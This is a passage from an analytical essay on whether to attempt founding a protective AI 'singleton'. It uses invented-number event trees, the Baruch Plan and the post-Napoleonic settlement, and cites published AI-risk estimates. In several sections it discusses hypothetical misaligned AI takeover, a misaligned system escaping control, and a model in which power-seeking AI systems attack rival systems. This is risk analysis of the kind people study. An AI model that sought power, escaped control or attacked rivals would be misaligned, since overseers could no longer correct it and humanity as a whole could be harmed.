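This shortcut no longer works if a failed attempt makes the world more dangerous. The table uses the same odds as before and the same made-up hazards of 0.2 per cent a year without a singleton and 0.02 per cent with one.

| What happens | Chance of surviving 500 years |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes an attempt | 37% |
| One attempt; failure leaves the hazard unchanged | 49% |
| One attempt; failure doubles the hazard for 50 years | 47% |
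| One attempt; failure doubles the hazard permanently | 35% |
| One attempt; failure halves the hazard permanently | 64% |

Fifty years of heightened danger make little difference over this horizon, but a permanent doubling makes the attempt slightly worse than doing nothing.

### How a failed bid raises the later hazard

Founders who fail have shown their rivals that they were willing to rule everyone. The rivals will probably arm themselves, start or speed up their own AI projects, and spend less time on safety. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this corresponds to a rise in enmity, which makes a disaster more likely.

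A bid that fails late also leaves most of its technology behind, and other people may obtain it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, and a history from Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, describes his information as a key factor in Soviet progress. Governments also give secrets away by mistake. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and was usually strict about secrecy, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and define what the public could be told, and he wrongly believed the report would be of little use to the Soviets. AI leaks could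 be worse, because a thief who copies a trained model has a working system, not just instructions for making one.

A failed bid that broke an agreement would make later agreements harder to reach, because each government needs some confidence that its rival will hold back too. A secret project that inspectors discovered at the last moment could destroy that confidence for decades and damage cooperation on unrelated dangers such as engineered pathogens.

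War damage is harder to assess. A war that destroyed hospitals, laboratories and governments would leave the survivors more vulnerable to the next pandemic. But if it also destroyed the few factories that make advanced chips, it might delay dangerous AI by years.

Finally, a misaligned system might fail to take over and still escape. Suppose it adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual hazard until somebody finds and removes it. If that happens at a rate of 20 per cent a year, the system adds about 2.4 per cent to the total risk. If the rate is 2 per cent a year, the system adds 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a founding project should develop ways to find and disable its own system before it needs them.

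### Why the one-time risk can recur

Establishment risk counts as a one-time risk because a successful founding happens once. The attempts may happen many times. With the odds above, the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. There is a 60 per cent chance that it fails and someone makes a second attempt, which adds another 6 percentage points, and a third attempt adds 3.6. If people keep trying until an attempt succeeds or ends in catastrophe, the total is

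0.10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 25 per cent.

A government that approves an attempt to found a protective superintelligence because the risk is 10 per cent may be starting a series of attempts with a total risk of 25 per cent. It can promise to stop after one failure, but it can't make that promise for its rivals or successors.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same odds. If founders learned enough from each failure to halve the chance of catastrophe next time, the total would be only about 14 per cent. If each failure instead made rivals more hostile and added 5 percentage points to that chance, the total would be about 34 per cent. Founders in a different country who never saw the first project's records are less likely to learn from its failure.

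Longer gaps between attempts also give other dangers more time to destroy humanity. If attempts are ten years apart and these dangers ordinarily have a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance that they do so before the series of attempts ends is about 3 per cent. If the first failure doubled the yearly risk, that chance would be nearly 6 per cent.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States made a serious proposal to give a single world authority a monopoly on atomic energy, the most dangerous technology of the time. The authority would have fallen well short of a singleton, because states would have kept their armies and most of their independence.

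The idea came from a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the committee thought inspections would not be enough. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work, while countries ran power stations under licence. According to a history from OSTI, part of the US Department of Energy, the committee left out enforcement because it didn't want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

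President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made enforcement central. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no great power should be able to veto it. Only the Authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives, and Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. Controls would be introduced in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the controls were working.

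The Soviet government objected to this order of events, in which its uranium would be surveyed early while American factories could go on producing bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism. He compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch, he said, wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would identify targets for a preventive attack. American allies dominated the United Nations, so losing the veto would have left Moscow with little protection. Time reported that even other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

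Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which every country would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Domestic courts would punish violations, and the veto would remain. The United States refused to disarm without a reliable way to detect a secret Soviet programme. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in November he agreed to add permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The two sides still disagreed about almost everything else. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. The talks dragged on until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*),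 by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan's failure does not by itself explain the arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required something like a much less ambitious Soviet Union.

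The failed negotiations therefore seem to have added little to the danger, which gives some support to the assumption that failed attempts do little harm. The bomb itself alarmed other countries much more. Its use against Japan sped up the Soviet programme and led Britain to restart its own. The founders of a protective singleton might likewise lose little if talks failed before they built a superintelligent system, but a great deal if they built it first and then failed to agree on who should control it.

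The plan also had a useful legacy in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The agency is weaker than the proposed Authority because it inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement of this kind may be far more feasible than a single monopoly, including for superintelligent AI. The weaker approach also had drawbacks. Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) notes that countries including France, India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear assistance under the American Atoms for Peace programme and later built weapons.

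The Baruch Plan is an imperfect guide to what would follow a failed AI bid. Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. We can therefore learn little from it about the failure of a sincere attempt. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add less and less strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI's value has no obvious plateau. The nuclear arms race could therefore settle into mutual deterrence, but after a failed AI bid, every new generation of systems might tempt somebody to try again.

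### Napoleon's bid and the order after it

Napoleon's attempt to dominate Europe ended in military defeat, and an unusually peaceful period followed. But a failed bid can soon recur. The victors exiled him to Elba in 1814, and he escaped in February 1815 and went back to war. They beat him again, at Waterloo, and still imposed fairly moderate terms. France lost a little territory, paid 700 million francs and had to support an army of occupation, according to Macmillan's *The European Balance of Power*. The historian Clive Emsley contrasts these terms with Napoleon's harsh treatment of the countries he defeated.

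The great powers of Europe did not fight one another again until 1854, and there was no general war until 1914. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, gives much of the credit to the settlement the victors negotiated at the Congress of Vienna. It satisfied their main needs without humiliating France, and its treaties gave every government something to lose from a new war. The powers also began to settle disputes at conferences, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, for example, the powers met in London and created and guaranteed an independent Belgium.

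Historians disagree about why this worked. One common explanation is that a balance of power discouraged new bids for dominance. Schroeder replies that Britain and Russia were too strong for the other three powers to balance. He thinks governments had learned from the wars that expansion would not make them secure. If he is right, countries can learn restraint from a failed bid even when they are strong enough to make the next one.

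This lesson doesn't always last. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, counts only three periods of close cooperation in modern history, beginning in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each followed a great war against a state that threatened to dominate the others. Such a war creates bonds among the victors, gives them a common fear of the loser and makes them reluctant to fight again. The first period lasted until 1854, though in its strongest form only until 1822. The second and third each lasted about a year. Germany tried again to dominate other states two decades after its defeat in 1918, and the third period was already ending when Baruch made his proposal.

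The comparison with Napoleon's defeat is most useful as a guide to treating defeated governments. Moderate terms gave France a place in the new order and less reason to overturn it. But nobody could occupy a nuclear-armed country after its AI bid failed, as the allies occupied France, or bring an escaped AI system into a peace settlement. A failed AI bid could also leave behind new technology for others to copy, which Napoleon's defeat did not. The order of 1815 followed more than two decades of war that killed millions of people, so it is a poor argument for risking failure. We also cannot learn from history how often failed bids are fatal to humanity, because we can study only those that humanity survived.

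### When failure leads to restraint

Governments can sometimes learn the same lesson from a near miss, without a great war. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they set up a direct communications link between their capitals and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. If a failed AI bid frightened governments into lasting cooperation, it could lower the later hazard, as in the last row of the first table.

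Poison gas is a similar case. Countries largely disregarded an 1899 ban on gas projectiles, as Summerscales notes, and used gas extensively in the First World War. After that experience they agreed to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Although the protocol had no means of enforcement, the major powers mostly refrained from using gas against one another's armies in the Second World War.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments became more careful about confronting each other, but they kept testing nuclear weapons underground, and the Soviet arsenal was several times larger ten years later. Governments might react similarly to a failed attempt to establish a single superintelligence, improving their emergency communications while racing faster to build AI.

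Jervis offers a way to think about which response is more likely. He argues that rivals cooperate more easily when exploiting a cooperative rival brings little extra gain, when being exploited is not much worse than open competition, and when open competition is much worse than cooperation. A standard result from game theory shows how some of these payoffs interact. Suppose that two governments repeatedly choose whether to hold back or race, and that if either cheats, both race from then on. Restraint is stable if

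δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where *T* is the payoff in one round from racing while the other side holds back, *R* is the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* is the payoff from a mutual race. As before, δ is the weight governments give to each round compared with the one before.

If *T* is 5, *R* is 4 and *P* is 1, the governments need to give the next round only 25 per cent as much weight as the present one. If a failed bid then revealed that superintelligence was within reach, raising *T* to 20, they would need to give the next round 84 per cent as much weight. If the same failure also convinced them that racing was terrible, lowering *P* to −10, the requirement would fall to 53 per cent. Many failures would encourage escalation by making the prize look close and also encourage restraint by making the race look deadly, as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

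Governments may also disagree about why the bid failed. Those that conclude nobody can control such a system will be more cautious, while those that blame only the founders' carelessness may expect to do better themselves. A shared investigation could help, but rivals would learn nothing from a project that failed in secret. The formula also relies on the threat of future retaliation, which is empty if the next attempt could give its founders complete control. In that case, governments would have to be afraid enough to create checks that stop an attempt before it succeeds.

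### Whether founders can stop halfway

Founders who discover that their project is more dangerous than expected should be able to abandon it. Whether they can do so safely depends partly on what they and others have already given up. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the stages of the Baruch Plan as containing a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages without losing much. But once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines and laboratories were, withdrawing would not have made their locations secret again.

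Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had planned to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement broke down. This would have made withdrawal fairer but perhaps more dangerous. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of these plants might need only 12 months to build a bomb, compared with several years if it started from nothing. Partners in an AI project would face the same difficulty if each kept a copy of the system. The copies would protect them from one another if the project collapsed, but would also give each partner a head start in the race that followed.

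A founder acting alone has a different problem, because rivals may not believe that it has stopped. Even if it deleted its most capable model, it would still have the staff, chips and knowledge to build another. Rivals who expect it to resume may attack or race anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next century is 18 per cent if the founder never starts, 25 per cent if it finishes the project, and 30 per cent if it stops halfway and provokes a race. The founder should then not start, but if it is already halfway, finishing is less risky than stopping.

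Stopping is easiest before the system can act without permission and before anyone has disarmed because they are relying on the project. Rivals could make stopping safer by agreeing in advance not to punish founders who stop and let inspectors confirm that they have. They would have to set the terms carefully, because a guarantee that founders would not be punished for failing could encourage more groups to try.

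## Adding up the risks and comparing them with a world that has no singleton

Misalignment, capture, war and failure are different ways for the same attempt to end, so founders have to judge them together. Risk analysts often do this with an event tree, which divides an undertaking into outcomes that exclude one another and gives each a probability. A founding has five main outcomes:

1. A well-governed protective singleton, with probability *g*.
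2. A captured singleton, with probability *c*. Its future is worth a fraction *v* of a good one.
3. A takeover by a misaligned system, with probability *m*.
4. A war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, with probability *w*.
5. A failed bid, with probability *f*. Several independent powers remain, with a hazard rate of h₂.

If misaligned takeover and ruinous war count as worth nothing, the value of trying over a horizon of *T* years is

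(g + c·v)·exp(−h₁T) + f·exp(−h₂T),

and the value of not trying is exp(−h₀T).

The table gives two invented examples. In the contested founding, one state goes ahead despite its rivals' resistance. In the agreed founding, the main rivals build the system together. Both set *v* at 0.3 and use the earlier hazards of 0.2 per cent a year without a singleton and 0.02 per cent with one.

| | Contested founding | Agreed founding |
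|---|---|---|
| Well-governed singleton | 45% | 85% |
| Captured singleton | 15% | 5% |
| Misaligned takeover | 15% | 5% |
| Ruinous war | 5% | 1% |
| Failed bid | 20% | 4% |
| Yearly hazard after a failed bid | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Value of trying, 100 years | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Value of trying, 1,000 years | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Not trying to establish a singleton is worth 0.82 over 100 years. The contested founding is much worse than that, and the agreed one is somewhat better. In the contested case, the two kinds of singleton contribute 0.495 × 0.98, or about 0.49, and the failed bid contributes 0.20 × 0.67, or about 0.13, for a total of about 0.62. If the chance of ruinous war were 0.2 per cent, as in the earlier example of preventive attack, instead of 5 per cent, and the difference were added to *g*, the total would still be only 0.67.

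Over 1,000 years, not trying is worth only 0.14, which is less than even the contested founding. The contested founding becomes better than not trying at a horizon of about 330 years. This result depends on the singleton keeping its hazard at a tenth of the old level throughout. It also compares the attempt only with never trying, which is easy to beat over 1,000 years. Founders who could have had the agreed founding would lose 0.30 by settling for the contested one.

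### The AI risk of a decentralised world

The figure of 0.82 is too high for the decentralised world, because its independent powers will probably build superintelligence too. If that transition has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the value of not trying to found a singleton falls to about 0.74 over a century. Only the difference in AI risk counts for or against a founding. On that assumption, a contested founding, with a 15 per cent chance of misaligned takeover, adds 5 percentage points to the risk the world would face anyway, while an agreed founding, with a 5 per cent chance, reduces it by 5 points.

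The world after a failed bid goes through the same transition, which lowers the figure for the contested founding slightly, to 0.61. The figure for the agreed founding stays at 0.88. For the contested founding to break even over a century, the transition risk in a decentralised world would have to be about 29 per cent.

Some published estimates come close to that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models states choosing between racing and pausing, uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It bases this on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control, and it acknowledges that the surveys are very uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20 per cent from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25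 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If the risk is 25 per cent, not trying to found a singleton is worth 0.61 and the contested founding is worth 0.59. But these estimates are for AI in general, including futures in which somebody tries to found a singleton, so they don't directly measure the risk in a decentralised world.

It is also easy to count a danger twice. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the risk among five scenarios. Its definition of an AI-caused catastrophe technically covered a nuclear war that an aligned system would have prevented, and the organisers confirmed that they meant to include such cases. The event tree already includes that war in h₀.

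Superintelligence would also change the later hazard. If several powers came through the transition and their systems halved the hazard by helping people defend themselves, not trying to establish a singleton would be worth 0.81, even after counting the 10 per cent transition risk. If the hazard doubled instead, it would be worth 0.60. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that the hazard could rise because many actors could gain the biotechnology or hacking tools to attack civilisation.

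A decentralised world may not stay decentralised, either. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, model a first AI system that attacks its potential rivals and a second that tries to defend itself in time. One system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second system is 15 days behind the first, and an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive. If the second system is 25 days behind, the attack comes first. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because it is the same for both systems in the model. In one example, with a lag of months and attacks that take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

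The model assumes that both systems seek power and that the first attacks as soon as it can and never bargains, so the 92 per cent figure is not a forecast. Someone who refuses to found a singleton may still end up living under one. If the chance of this over the century were 30 per cent, and the unplanned singleton were worth no more than a captured one, not trying would be worth about 0.66, only slightly more than the contested founding.

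### Published comparisons

Forecasters rarely give separate risk estimates for a world with one dominant AI system and a world with several. The nearest published comparison, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is qualitative. It rates the level of each major risk under four responses to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development.

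| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

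The American project resembles the contested founding, and light regulation resembles the decentralised world as it is now. The risk of losing control is high in both, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. The project reduces the risk of misuse but increases the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, but a more optimistic reader would rate that risk lower. On a three-level scale, "high" could also mean either 20 or 90 per cent.

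*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates of the risk of AI takeover that range from 7 per cent, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, to 75 per cent, with almost no effort. If the decentralised world faced the 75 per cent risk, not trying to found a singleton would be worth 0.20 over a century. Cooperation that cut the risk to 7 per cent would raise this to 0.76 without any singleton. An agreed founding with the same 7 per cent risk of misalignment, and two points less for *g*, would be worth 0.86. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the cooperation, and the singleton adds a smaller amount by lowering the later hazard.

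Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge a world with many superintelligent systems safer than a world with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, so a single winner would probably be misaligned, while a tenth of a large population would be aligned. People might also survive by joining a coalition, as small states do.

How much this helps depends on how many allies humanity needs. With ten systems whose chances of being aligned are independent, at least one is aligned 65 per cent of the time, at least two 26 per cent and at least three 7 per cent. If people need three allies, a single system is the better bet. Shared flaws would also remove much of the advantage of having many systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that long wars between the systems could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on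 a single system might be safer.

### Why the risks move together

An attempt to establish a singleton has to avoid war, misalignment and capture. If each has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the attempt and the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 51 per cent. But they are not independent, because the same conditions affect all of them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a single race would make war and loss of control more likely, while each side also risked being overtaken.

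Suppose that conditions are equally likely to be calm, with a 5 per cent chance of each danger, or hostile, with a 35 per cent chance of each. The average chance of each danger is still 20 per cent, but the attempt now escapes all three 57 per cent of the time, because the failures cluster in hostile conditions. The chance of escaping all three is 86 per cent in calm conditions and 27 per cent in hostile ones. Founders who multiply together the average chances of escaping each danger would get 51 per cent, which is slightly too pessimistic for the average attempt and far too optimistic for one in hostile conditions.

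Solving alignment may also not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* points out that it would leave other routes to catastrophe open, including misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what people ask. In the contested founding, removing misalignment entirely and adding its 15 points to *g* raises the value of trying from 0.62 to 0.77 over a century. If everyone had the solution, the decentralised world would no longer face that risk either, and not trying would be worth 0.82 again.

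Worse, a measure meant to reduce one risk can increase another. Rendall and colleagues warn, for example, that building a lead to allow time for safety work can also raise the risks of attack and capture. Governments that had succeeded in aligning one generation of AI might also become complacent about the next.

The tree gives a rough way to weigh such trades. Over a century, moving one percentage point from *g* to misaligned takeover or ruinous war lowers the value of trying by 0.98 points. Moving it to capture lowers the value by 0.69 points, and moving it to a failed bid lowers it by 0.31. If secrecy cut the chance of ruinous war in the contested founding from 5 to 1 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 5.7 points to the chance of capture.

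These rates depend on the time horizon. Over 100 years, a failed bid in the contested case is about a third as bad as a misaligned takeover. Over 1,000 years it is almost as bad, because a world with the higher hazard will probably not last that long.

### What waiting is worth

Founding a singleton is close to irreversible, but founders who wait can usually still go ahead later, so waiting has what economists call option value. Suppose that an attempt is equally likely to go like the contested example or the agreed one, and that founders could find out which through ten years of diplomacy. The table leaves out the AI transition risk.

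| Policy | Value over 100 years | Value over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Found now | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Never found | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Over a century, waiting ten years is best because the founders would then go ahead only if conditions turned out to be good. Over 1,000 years, they would go ahead in either case, so what they learned by waiting wouldn't change their decision, and the delay would add ten years of the risk of having no singleton. Waiting would still be better if it had more than about a 7 per cent chance of turning a contested founding into an agreed one.

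Waiting ten years gives rivals time to make a contested bid. Over the 100-year horizon, founding now is better than waiting only if the chance of such a bid exceeds about 41 per cent. That is a high threshold in quiet times, but a government in a close race might well believe that the chance is higher.

Barnett and Scher want humanity to secure this option by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, so people who disagree about the danger could still support it. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, goes further and proposes a temporary pause on frontier research by the United States and China.

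However, the option may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be hard to monitor. An off switch also carries a risk of capture, since a government could abuse the power to shut down other people's computers. Barnett and Scher think careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce this risk, but they still rate the danger of bad lock-in under a halt as moderate.

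### Whether such numbers can guide a decision

All the probabilities in the tree are guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that guesses of this kind should not influence governments at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids from physics and the record of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so they must rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

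The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by present AI would be little evidence about the technology people are worried about.

A forecaster's good track record is also weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1 per cent. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for an entire career without anyone being able to detect it.

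In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that probabilities make people accountable for their beliefs and can complement methods such as scenario planning. A reader of the original essay objects more directly that if nobody can estimate existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but the reader thinks governments should also check that their policies help if the danger is high.

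Founders can make that check without settling on one hazard rate. On the assumptions of the two examples, an agreed founding beats not trying over a century if h₀ is above about 0.12 per cent a year. If failure doubles the hazard, a contested founding requires h₀ above 0.6 per cent, which means about a 46 per cent chance of catastrophe within the century. Adding a 10 per cent AI transition risk to the decentralised world lowers these thresholds to about 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. Ord's estimate of 0.18 per cent, which already includes AI, is well below the threshold for a contested founding, and the tournament's estimates are lower still. The case against a contested founding over a century therefore holds across a wide range of hazard estimates. The case for an agreed founding is less secure, because it depends on cooperation making the AI safer.

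In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead when the probabilities behind them could be wrong by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 per cent. Suppose that founding a singleton carries a 5 per cent risk of misalignment if one theory of AI is right and a 95 per cent risk if another is, and that the first theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The typical risk is 5 per cent, but the average is 14 per cent. Founders who must decide now should use the average, because they can't go back if the second theory proves correct. The gap between the two figures shows how much they could gain by finding out which theory is right before they decide.

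Some assumptions are easier to see in separate scenarios than in an average. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, describe five possible futures for advanced AI, including a plateau in capabilities, the concentration of corporate power and a rapid takeoff. Founders could fill in the tree separately for each. Nobody would have the technology to found a singleton in a plateau, and the ten-year wait might not be possible in a rapid takeoff.

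Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that AI risk has a baseline. People can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But companies make their AI systems controllable as part of making a good product, so an estimate that assumed no safety effort would describe an unrealistic world. The reader concludes that the probabilistic approach is useless, but the event tree doesn't need a baseline without safety effort. It compares two complete courses of action, each with whatever safety work people would really do. Anyone who quotes a 10 per cent AI risk for the decentralised world therefore has to specify what its companies and governments would be doing to reduce that risk.

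Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection is harder to answer with better arithmetic. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those who want restrictions must justify their estimates to the public. A protective singleton would restrict everyone, including billions of people who never voted for its founders. The founders' private estimate that trying is worth 0.88 and not trying 0.74 would not meet that standard, even if it were right.
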